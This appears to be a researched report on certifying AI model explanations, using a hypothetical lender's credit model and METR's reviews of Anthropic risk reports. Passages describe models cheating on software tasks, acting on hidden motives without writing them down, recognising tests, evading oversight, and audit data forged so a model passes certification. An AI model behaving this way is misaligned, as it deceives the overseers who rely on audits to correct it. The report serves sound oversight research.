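*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor that chooses its own queries and receives a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor has to find out whether a model is sensitive to one input, such as home zip code in loan decisions. The baseline method is the sampling test described above, which checks random pairs of applications that differ only in that input, without using the explanations.

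Truthful explanations can make the audit much faster. For a linear model, one counterfactual explanation is enough, because the nearest application with a different outcome differs from the original in the direction of the model's weights. If the two have the same zip code, the weight on zip code is zero. Decision trees require more queries. In an audit concerning the customer's sex on a dataset of credit-card defaults, an auditor who was shown the path through the tree needed 17 queries on average for a tree of depth 9, compared with 176 for random testing. At depth 15, the figures were 54 and 905.

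The advantage depends on the developer telling the truth. If the developer answers every query from a model other than the real one, no choice of queries will reveal this. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party that answers instead. If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are false, the auditor can catch some lies. To check a counterfactual, it can submit the altered application and see whether the outcome changes, though confirming that no closer counterfactual exists can be very hard. To check a rule said to hold for a stated share of a region, it can sample the region and compare the share it finds with the stated one.

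That comparison may require more samples than it saves. Checking the stated share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes up to about 18,400 samples, by the formula in *XAudit*. Testing 299 pairs directly would rule out a 1% failure rate for the input the certifier cares about. *XAudit* therefore recommends the baseline without explanations if the developer is likely to lie.

### Testing what language models say about themselves

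If the lender has a language model read the applications, the model can write an explanation of each decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next.

The study used 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model answered a question about one case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer on a related case, once without the explanation and once with it. There were 7,000 such pairs. In most datasets, the related case was a real record that differed in at most two features. This avoided the implausible combinations that artificial changes can create and allowed for some interactions between features.

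The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, this normalised simulatability gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, or 4 to 11 extra correct predictions per 100. Part of the shortfall from 100% came from models giving different answers to the same question. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 36%, but even a perfect predictor of its most likely answers would have scored only 78%.

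To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, the researchers swapped in explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence that the explanations contain information about the particular model, but the other models' explanations gave most of the same benefit.

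Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors read the explanation and then wrongly predicted the decision in the related case. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing, which would kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It did nothing, and its explanation was that it would avoid intervening when equal numbers were at stake. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A certifier who had read only the explanation would have expected it to do nothing again.

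These results justify using language models' explanations to make predictions that can be tested, and they give the lender's certifier a way to compare different models' explanations. They do not justify relying on an untested explanation of a single refusal. Mayne and colleagues say their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether explanations would remain as useful if a model had a reason to hide how it decides.

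## The case for access to the model and technical proof

A certifier who tests the lender's decisions still relies on the developer's claim that the tested model is the one the lender uses. Supporters of deeper access want to end this reliance by having the certifier examine the model itself or, if the developer must keep it secret, receive proof that each explanation came from that model.

Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a summary of a paper its staff helped write, argues that auditors should know that a model "does the right thing for the right reason". A credit model might make good decisions this year only because house prices are rising in some areas. An auditor who had seen how it made those decisions could warn the lender before prices fell.

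### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor submits inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input). Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

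| Access | What the lender's certifier could repeat | A statement it could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | SHAP, LIME and counterfactual analyses | "Changing the postcode never overturns a refusal" |
| Decisions and scores | The same analyses, in finer detail | "Postcode has no effect on an applicant's score" |
| Documents and internal results | The developer's reported tests, if it also supplies the model | "None of our analyses pointed to postcode" |
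| Weights and activations | Studies of the network's internal computation | "Nothing inside the model carries postcode to the output" |
| Training data and earlier versions | Comparisons between stages of training | "The last stage of training removed the use of location" |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because such access shows how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for judging explanations. They write that attribution methods that use only inputs and outputs often mislead, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to suit it without correcting the underlying reasoning.

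Documents help only if they are detailed enough to check. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR, which evaluates AI models, received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The paper classes such yes-or-no assurances as minimal disclosure and full internal reports as comprehensive.

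White-box access can expose problems that tests of a model's decisions miss by chance. In Shakhovska and colleagues' compromised model, for instance, a certifier could see the large weight on an input that was always zero during certification. But in a neural network, an input's effect is spread over many weights, so the certifier needs special techniques to find it.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access required by the evidence a law accepts and the access independent evaluators can get. They coded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary commitments for what developers must show, what that requirement assumes about the model, what evidence counts, and how much access an outsider would need to check it. They then compared the access needed with the access evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely had under voluntary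 agreements in 2024 and 2025.

A green rating means outsiders can routinely check the claims. Amber means they could do so in part or under special access arrangements, and red means they would need access that evaluators don't currently have at scale. No instrument is green for all its claims, though Singapore's AI Verify is part green and part amber. A UN resolution has no rating. The table contains 16 amber ratings and three red ones, although the text mentions four red. The red entries in the table are two Californian bills, one of them vetoed, and a group of EU AI Act provisions that includes Articles 14 and 43, which apply to the lender's model.

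The ratings are rough. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. The colours also don't follow from the definition alone. Several instruments rated amber accept evidence that requires only a model's outputs, which evaluators can already get. The ratings seem to depend partly on whether such evidence could support the instrument's most demanding claims, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding involves judgement. The inventory is therefore better evidence that a mismatch exists than of how large it is.

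### Three kinds of evidence from inside a model

Seth and Sankarapu, who work for the company Lexsi Labs, propose that evaluators collect three kinds of internal evidence in addition to behavioural tests.

**A linear probe** is a simple classifier that looks for a concept in a model's activations. To build one for the lender, the certifier would run thousands of applications, record the activations $h$ in one layer, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

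$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

when the applicant lives in area 12 and not otherwise. If the probe works on new applications, that layer contains information about area 12. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95–99% of a language model's deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

However, a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. The lender's network receives postcode as an input, so a probe might find it in an early layer even if later layers don't use it. Incomes also differ between areas, so the activations of a model that never received a postcode could still contain information about where someone lives.

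**Activation patching** tests whether the model uses the information. The certifier runs two applications that differ only in postcode, copies the activations of selected units from one run into the other, and checks whether the score changes. In the earlier example, an applicant for an unsecured loan scored 0.6 in area 12 and 0.4 elsewhere. If copying one group of units from the second run into the first lowers her score from 0.6 to 0.4, that group carries the effect of her postcode, which would refute the claim that nothing inside the model does. If the score stays at 0.6, the effect may run through other units, or through two groups that can each produce it alone.

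**A before-and-after comparison** examines the model before and after a stage of training. Seth and Sankarapu would use it to show that the internal structure behind a safe behaviour emerged during safety training. The lender's developer might say that the final stage of training removed the model's reliance on location. If the developer has kept the earlier version, the certifier could repeat the patching on both versions and, if the claim is true, should find an effect only in the earlier one.

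They suggest trying all three in a pilot with pass marks fixed in advance. A probe would need to score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Disabling the components identified by patching would have to shift the model's refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference would have to be positive. An independent body would set these pass marks so that a developer and its verifier could not agree on lower ones. The verifier would work within a fixed computing limit, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and publish the outcome even if it failed to reproduce the developer's results.

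Fixed pass marks would help two assessors reach the same verdict, as the accountants' rules require. But the assessors would only be agreeing that a probe scored 0.95. Someone would still have to show that a model whose probe scores that high works as the developer says.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list concept erasure, another technique that might help with proxies. An evaluator removes a feature from the model's internal representation and observes whether the model's behaviour changes. Erasing the information that identifies an applicant's area could reveal that the model uses housing type as a stand-in for postcode. But it might also erase legitimate financial information that varies by area, so a changed decision would not prove that the model used a proxy.

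### How ExpProof proves where an explanation came from

Many developers will not hand over their weights. *ExpProof* lets a bank keep them secret and still prove that it computed an explanation from a fixed model by a declared method. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The protocol has four main steps:

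1. **Commit to the weights.** The bank publishes a string computed from its model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, and the bank cannot feasibly find different weights that match it. It therefore cannot switch models later without detection. The model's general architecture is public.
2. **Commit to the randomness.** LIME uses random variants of an applicant, so a bank could try many sets and keep the most flattering explanation. To prevent this, the bank commits to a random number in advance, and the customer supplies another with the application. The sum of the two determines the variants, so neither side can choose them.
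3. **Compute the explanation.** The model $f$ decides on the application and on $n$ variants $z_1, \dots, z_n$. The bank then finds the weights $w$ of a simple linear rule that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left(f(z_i) - w^\top z_i\right)^2 + \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Here $\pi_i$ can give closer variants more influence, and the last term pushes unimportant weights towards zero. The inputs with the largest weights form the explanation.

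4. **Prove the computation.** The bank produces a proof that it used the committed weights and random number and ran the model correctly on every variant. Solving the minimisation again inside the proof would be slow, so the proof shows only that the reported solution is within a small tolerance of the best possible one. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the model.

The researchers tested the protocol on three public datasets, two of them about credit, with 14 to 23 inputs. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six decision trees. Each explanation used 300 variants and named five inputs. BorderLIME, a variation on LIME, first looks for a nearby case that gets the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there. The table gives averages for the version of each method that the researchers consider most practical.

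| Model | Method | Time to create proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 20,000 applications would take about 16 days on the researchers' 64-processor server. That would be practical for a lender with a similarly small model.

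### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME as declared on the committed model, but not that LIME described the model faithfully. In the area 12 example, a similar protocol for SHAP would have produced a valid proof of the misleading zero for postcode. *ExpProof* measured faithfulness separately, by comparing the predictions of LIME's simple rule with the model's own at 1,000 points near each applicant. A customer who checks the proof does not learn how closely those predictions matched.

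*ExpProof* cannot detect models trained to give innocent explanations, and it refers readers to proofs of training for that problem. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines decision trees. The developer proves that its model results from running the declared training algorithm on a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops proofs of training for large language models.

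But a developer can follow the declared training procedure and still use manipulated data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who knows the audit data can forge training data to produce a model that passes the audit and fails afterwards. One such model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable, even though the cryptography itself worked. The remedy is to use audit data that are independent of the model and its training data, which a certifier can do by drawing its sample after the developer has committed to a model.

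According to *Beyond Training* (2026), proofs for the most capable models would also be far too expensive to be commercially viable, and none of the four vendors it studied offers them.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware offers a cheaper way to show which model produced an explanation. A tamper-proof log cannot do this alone. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) points out that such a log prevents later changes to an explanation, but an attacker who controls the server could fabricate the explanation before storing it. The paper considers secure hardware the strongest available protection.

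A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the owner's software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how it supports remote attestation, in which someone elsewhere receives signed evidence linking an output to the program that produced it. Unlike an officer's signed statement, this technical attestation does not depend on anyone's honesty about what ran.

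*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing system built on this basis. The developer uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and data. Neither sees the other's material. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of each item, runs the test, and publishes a signed record that links the fingerprints to the result. When someone later uses the model, the hardware checks that its fingerprint matches the audited one and attaches evidence of the match to the model's answer.

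The lender's certifier could upload the postcode test for all 20,000 applications and learn whether any decision changed. The lender could show that it uses the same model, and the certifier would not see the weights at any point. If the certifier uploaded a SHAP analysis instead, the record would prove that the scores came from the certified model, but their faithfulness would be as uncertain as before.

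Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on a similar ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip, though the graphics chip ran the uncompressed model. The secure version produced about 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. Most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics chip, and they expected a production system with secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

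More recently, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, combined a secure Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip to attest to the training, evaluation and use of large language models. They report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. By comparison, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites zero-knowledge proofs that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as training the model, even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use.

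To get this speed, the certifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust whoever runs the data centre to keep attackers away from the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude from their guarantees both physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* adds that an attacker may replace the weights after the hardware has taken their fingerprint. A check when the model loads could miss this switch, so a certifier should ask for evidence that covers the whole run.

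### Confidentiality, cost and expertise

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that auditors might leak or steal the model. Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. An auditor could develop its analysis on a mock model and then have the developer run it on the real one. Auditors could also sign contracts that penalise disclosure and work in a secure room at the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. No arrangement is perfectly safe, because even limited internal information can reveal more than intended. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to its outputs.

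Experience with the largest models is limited. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware for mutually protected evaluations, but only on small systems not in commercial use. A credit model with 40 inputs is much easier to handle, because the certifier could examine it on a single computer at the developer's office. Most of the cost would be staff time.

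Outside evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, they could run existing tests but would struggle to design new ones, and investigating a developer's explanation would probably require some tests designed for that model.

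Technical proof does not remove the need for expertise either. Secure hardware will attest to a test's result even if the test is faulty. If the certifier's code accidentally replaced each postcode with itself, no decision would change, and the signed record of that result would still be genuine. Experts have to read the code and judge whether the declared explanation method suits the model.

### Full access without a way to confirm the explanation

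A certifier with the weights, activations and training records has everything that determines the model's behaviour, but no accepted method for confirming that a short explanation of that behaviour is correct. Casper and colleagues argue that a thorough understanding of a model's computations could provide evidence that a failure does not exist, which a finite number of queries cannot do without further assumptions. They acknowledge that researchers have achieved such understanding only for simple tasks and that extending it to larger ones is an open challenge.

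Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that another laboratory might reproduce a probe, and patching might have the predicted effect, even though neither has captured what matters for safety. They answer that agreement between three lines of evidence is more convincing than any one alone. This reply would be stronger if the lines were independent. In their protocol, the before-and-after comparison checks when the probe's pattern or the patched components emerged, so if those were misidentified, the comparison could repeat the mistake.

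The case for access is stronger when the certifier is trying to refute an explanation. One successful patch disproves the claim that nothing inside the lender's model carries postcode to the output, and a certifier that sees only the model's decisions might never find that evidence. If 500 attempts fail, the claim has survived a serious test, but another assessor who chose different units might still find a path. Planted-flaw tests, in which investigators search for a deliberately built-in fault, could show how often such searches succeed. Without a known success rate, the certifier can report which interventions it tried and what happened, but it has no grounds to certify that no path exists.

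## The case for weighing explanations within a safety case

Assessors in most fields combine evidence that might be wrong. Someone approving a bridge may weigh an engineer's calculation, a load test and an inspector's notes without proof that any of them is correct. Assessors could treat an explanation of an AI model in the same way, provided that the weight they give it reflects how often the method that produced it has been right on models whose correct explanation was already known.

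The sceptics give the developer's SHAP result no weight because nobody knows how often SHAP reports a zero for postcode when postcode does matter. A laboratory could measure this by building some credit models that use postcode and some that do not, having the developer's analysts explain all of them without knowing which are which, and counting the errors. If the analysts caught 80% of the models that use postcode, their finding no use of postcode in the lender's model would be some evidence that it does not use postcode, and the certifier should take that evidence into account.

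The proposal matters most for claims that a certifier cannot test directly. A certifier can change the postcode in an application to see whether postcode alone changes the decision, but no test of manageable size covers every combination of inputs that might act as a proxy for postcode.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support. The argument states why the smaller claims together establish the main one. For the lender, the main claim might be "Version 3.1 does not refuse people unsecured loans because of where they live", divided like this:

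| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Changing only the postcode leaves decisions the same | The certifier's test of 20,000 past decisions |
| No combination of other inputs stands in for postcode | The developer's study of the network's circuits; a comparison of refusal rates between areas for applicants with similar finances |
| The lender runs the version that the certifier tested | Matching file fingerprints |
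| The lender will notice if any of this changes | A monthly repeat of the tests |

An assessor can challenge the argument even if all the evidence is sound. For example, if loan officers may overrule the model, location could affect a refusal after the model has finished, and none of the four claims covers that. The explanation supports only the claim about stand-ins, and it is one of two pieces of evidence for that claim.

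Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure on a much larger scale. Its part on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of their behaviour.

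### Taking the explanation out

A certifier can find out how much a safety case depends on an explanation by removing the explanation and checking which claims the remaining evidence supports. In the lender's case, the comparison between areas would remain. If it covers enough applicants and shows no material difference, it supports the main claim without the explanation, and an error in the circuit study would matter little. If the comparison is too small to be conclusive, the claim about stand-ins depends on the explanation, and the certifier needs a record of how reliable the method behind it has been. Without that record, the certifier should drop the claim about stand-ins and certify only the narrower one about postcode.

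The deletion has to include whatever the explanation influenced. Suppose the circuit study identified housing type and length of residence as the only plausible stand-ins, and the certifier therefore tested only those two. The test results are still sound without the study, but the certifier relied on it when deciding not to test for others.

The certifier should try deleting an explanation only if it helps the developer. If the circuit study had found a path from postcode to the output, for example, deleting that finding would make the safety case look stronger than it is.

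METR wanted Anthropic to make this kind of check easier. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) criticises the company for leaving unclear which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change Anthropic's conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

### Measuring a method on planted flaws

In a planted-flaw test, investigators examine a model without knowing what fault, if any, it contains. The detection rate of their methods is the share of planted faults they find across many models. They also need to examine sound models, because a method that reported a fault in every model would be useless despite its perfect detection rate.

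METR comments on two 2025 studies of a language model with a planted flaw, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks and colleagues and *Automated Auditing* by Bricken and colleagues. The language model was trained on fake documents describing made-up biases in the reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. Human and AI auditors were able to catch the resulting behaviour, especially if they could see the training data. A certifier without that data could not assume that it would do as well.

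Anthropic cited the trials as support for its own audits. METR found the approach promising but thought the company might be overstating the results. The planted behaviour was broad, common, easy to trigger and surprising, so it was not especially hard to find. METR wrote that finding it "tells us little" about whether Anthropic would catch much subtler or rarer faults.

METR faced a similar problem when it considered testing Anthropic's monitors, which are meant to detect misbehaviour, on examples METR had assembled. It dropped the idea after talking to the company's researchers, because the behaviour in the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. A poor score would have revealed little about how well the monitors did their usual work.

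Realistic flaws are easier to plant in a credit model. The laboratory could train one on loan records from officers who had turned down people from certain areas, so that the model would pick up the fault from data, as it might in practice. The mix of faults could still be wrong. Suppose the laboratory plants 20 flaws. In 14 models postcode has a simple, direct effect, and the analysts find all 14. In the other six it matters only in combination with another input, and they find two. Their detection rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%. But if nine in ten natural flaws are of the combined kind, the rate for natural flaws is

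$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.4$$

The same method would find only 40% of the flaws that occur in practice. The laboratory can reduce this risk by reporting a separate detection rate for each kind of flaw, so the certifier can apply the rate for the kind it is worried about.

Small trials add more uncertainty. Even if the 20 flaws were a fair sample of natural ones, detecting 16 of them would give a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94% for the true detection rate. The results for the six combined flaws alone would be compatible with almost any rate.

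### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that, before seeing the developer's explanation, the certifier puts the chance that some combination of inputs stands in for postcode at 10%. The method behind the explanation detects 80% of such flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. The developer reports that it found nothing. With $F$ for "the model has the flaw" and $C$ for "the report is clean", Bayes' rule gives

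$$P(F \mid C) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.020}{0.875} \approx 2.3\%$$

The same calculation is easier to follow for 1,000 models, of which 100 have the flaw:

| | Method detects 80% of flaws | Method detects 40% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models with a clean report | 20 | 60 |
| Sound models with a clean report | 855 | 855 |
| Share of clean reports that hide a flaw | 2.3% | 6.6% |

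If the method detects 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of natural ones, the real risk after a clean report is 6.6%, almost three times what the certifier would calculate from the trial. The report has still reduced the risk from 10%, so it deserves some weight even at the lower detection rate. Whether that is enough for a certificate depends on how much risk the certifier can accept. With a limit of 5%, it would issue the certificate if the method detected 80% of natural flaws, but refuse it if the method detected only 40%.

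An alarm would be informative at either rate. Of the 1,000 models, the better method would flag 80 flawed ones and 45 sound ones, so 64% of its alarms would be correct. The weaker method's alarms would be correct 47% of the time. A developer who reports a flaw in its own model therefore gives the certifier much stronger evidence than one who reports finding none.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

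Few certifiers have had to weigh interpretability and other evidence about a model's inner workings in this way. The closest example is METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports arguing that its Claude models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR doesn't issue certificates, but its reviewers had to decide how far Anthropic's account of its own models supported that conclusion.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which dealt with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, concluded that misaligned actions by the company's models carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a later catastrophe. METR's summary of the public evidence lists capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour, the planted-flaw trials, experience with deployed models and details of safeguards, but has no separate entry for interpretability.

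METR read the unredacted report, along with a draft of an internal review, sample data from earlier assessments and internal evidence about the model's ability to work autonomously. It also gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that the company had not trained the model's chain of thought to win human approval, since such training could make the chain of thought look more innocent than the model's actual reasoning.

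Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, the company looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A procedure that accepted the first answer with a signature would have recorded an apparently honest mistake.

METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, had grown between models. METR also wanted to look for discrepancies by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time of the review, it had spoken to one and had noticed no substantial inconsistency.

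The reviewers' main criticism was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with a deceptive motive would have to work out its strategy in words, where monitors could see it. METR replied that a model might learn in training to act on such a motive without writing it down, and that it might also recognise a test silently. The reviewers still agreed that the risk was low, because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. During the exchange, METR's list of significant issues fell from six to three.

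### A clean assessment of unknown sensitivity

The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, names interpretability as one part of an "alignment assessment", a set of checks for dangerous goals that also includes simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) rates the assessment as a whole and gives no separate verdict on the interpretability work.

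Anthropic claimed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and METR agreed. Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, but METR's verdict on this claim was "Uncertain". In terms of the Bayesian example, METR accepted that the report was clean but was uncertain about the detection rate.

Its first main reason was that models can probably tell that artificial scenarios are artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected their behaviour. Its second was that Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways that the assessment had not caught. For instance, it cheated in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's sets of long software tasks. These faults were minor compared with a hidden plan, but an assessment that missed them might have missed others.

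METR saw all five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and sent the company more than two dozen questions. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions, but some of Anthropic's private answers affected them, not always in the company's favour. Anthropic disclosed that a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered problems in the company's other experiments.

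Another weak point was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, the main evidence that the model could not replace a junior researcher. According to the report, none of them thought it could do so within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them.

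The reviewers nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low. They added that they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### The same conclusion on other evidence

Outside evidence mattered even more in May 2026. METR (2026) examined another Anthropic argument, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. This argument also relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

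METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. This is close to the deletion test in practice, since METR set the developer's evidence aside and still found enough support for the claim. METR's agreement therefore did not show that the developer's evidence was sound, but a reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily have thought that it did.

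A certifier often cannot rely on a record of use without incidents, because the record exists only after release and a certificate usually has to come before. The record also covers only harm that people notice. A system could refuse thousands of applicants because of where they live without any of them knowing the reason.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report raised a different problem. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

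METR had far more access for its work on automated research, published in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August and October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in tone about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa reports that the public version described AI as speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the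 central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers must therefore trust how METR weighed the evidence as well as its honesty, and they would have to trust a certifier in the same way if a certificate were based on confidential explanations. Planted-flaw tests have an advantage here because a laboratory can run them on models built for the purpose and publish the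 detection rate without revealing anything about the developer's product.

By November, Anthropic was also using interpretability to look for one of the weaknesses METR had raised in March. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether Claude Mythos 5.2 treated audit scenarios as tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Even so, the explanation counts against the developer's case because it gives a reason to trust the behavioural audit less, though it is as hard to verify as a favourable explanation.

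### When one mistake affects several pieces of evidence

A safety case with four pieces of evidence is not much stronger than a case with one if the same mistake could have produced all four. This is a serious objection to weighing explanations, because the developer usually supplies most of the evidence.

Suppose the lender's developer uses two methods, each with 80% detection and 5% false alarms, and both reports are clean. If the methods make their errors independently, they both miss a flaw in only 4% of flawed models, and the risk that the model is flawed falls from 10% to about 0.5%. If they always make the same errors, the second report adds nothing and the risk stays at 2.3%, where the first report left it. If the second method finds 30% of the flaws that the first one misses, the risk is about 1.7%, and a certifier who assumed independence would understate it by a factor of more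 than three.

METR found this kind of dependence in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had examined eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. Its arguments about three of them relied on the same alignment assessment, so METR's doubts about that assessment weakened all three. In some of the tests, an older Claude model graded the newer one, and related models may miss the same problems. METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements.

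The claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* are similarly connected. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to evade oversight unnoticed. If that is false, good behaviour by earlier models and a clean alignment assessment are both much weaker evidence, since a model that could pass one check by deception might also pass the other that way.

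Supporters of weighing can reply that dependence between methods is measurable. A laboratory can run two methods on the same 20 planted flaws and count how many both miss. If each method misses four, the laboratory should expect about one shared miss if the misses are independent. Four shared misses would suggest that the second method adds little. Twenty flaws are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to detect that two methods are nearly the same.

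The certifier can also use evidence that the developer did not produce, as METR did with its own tests. For the lender, this might be a comparison of refusal rates from the lender's own records, since an error in the developer's circuit study could not affect it. If the certifier cannot measure dependence or find outside evidence, it should count related methods as one. In this example, it would keep the figure of 2.3%.

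### Weights that nobody has measured

Another objection is that the figures look scientific but are guesses. No survey shows that 10% of credit models have a hidden stand-in for postcode, and the detection rate for natural flaws is unknown. The result depends heavily on both:

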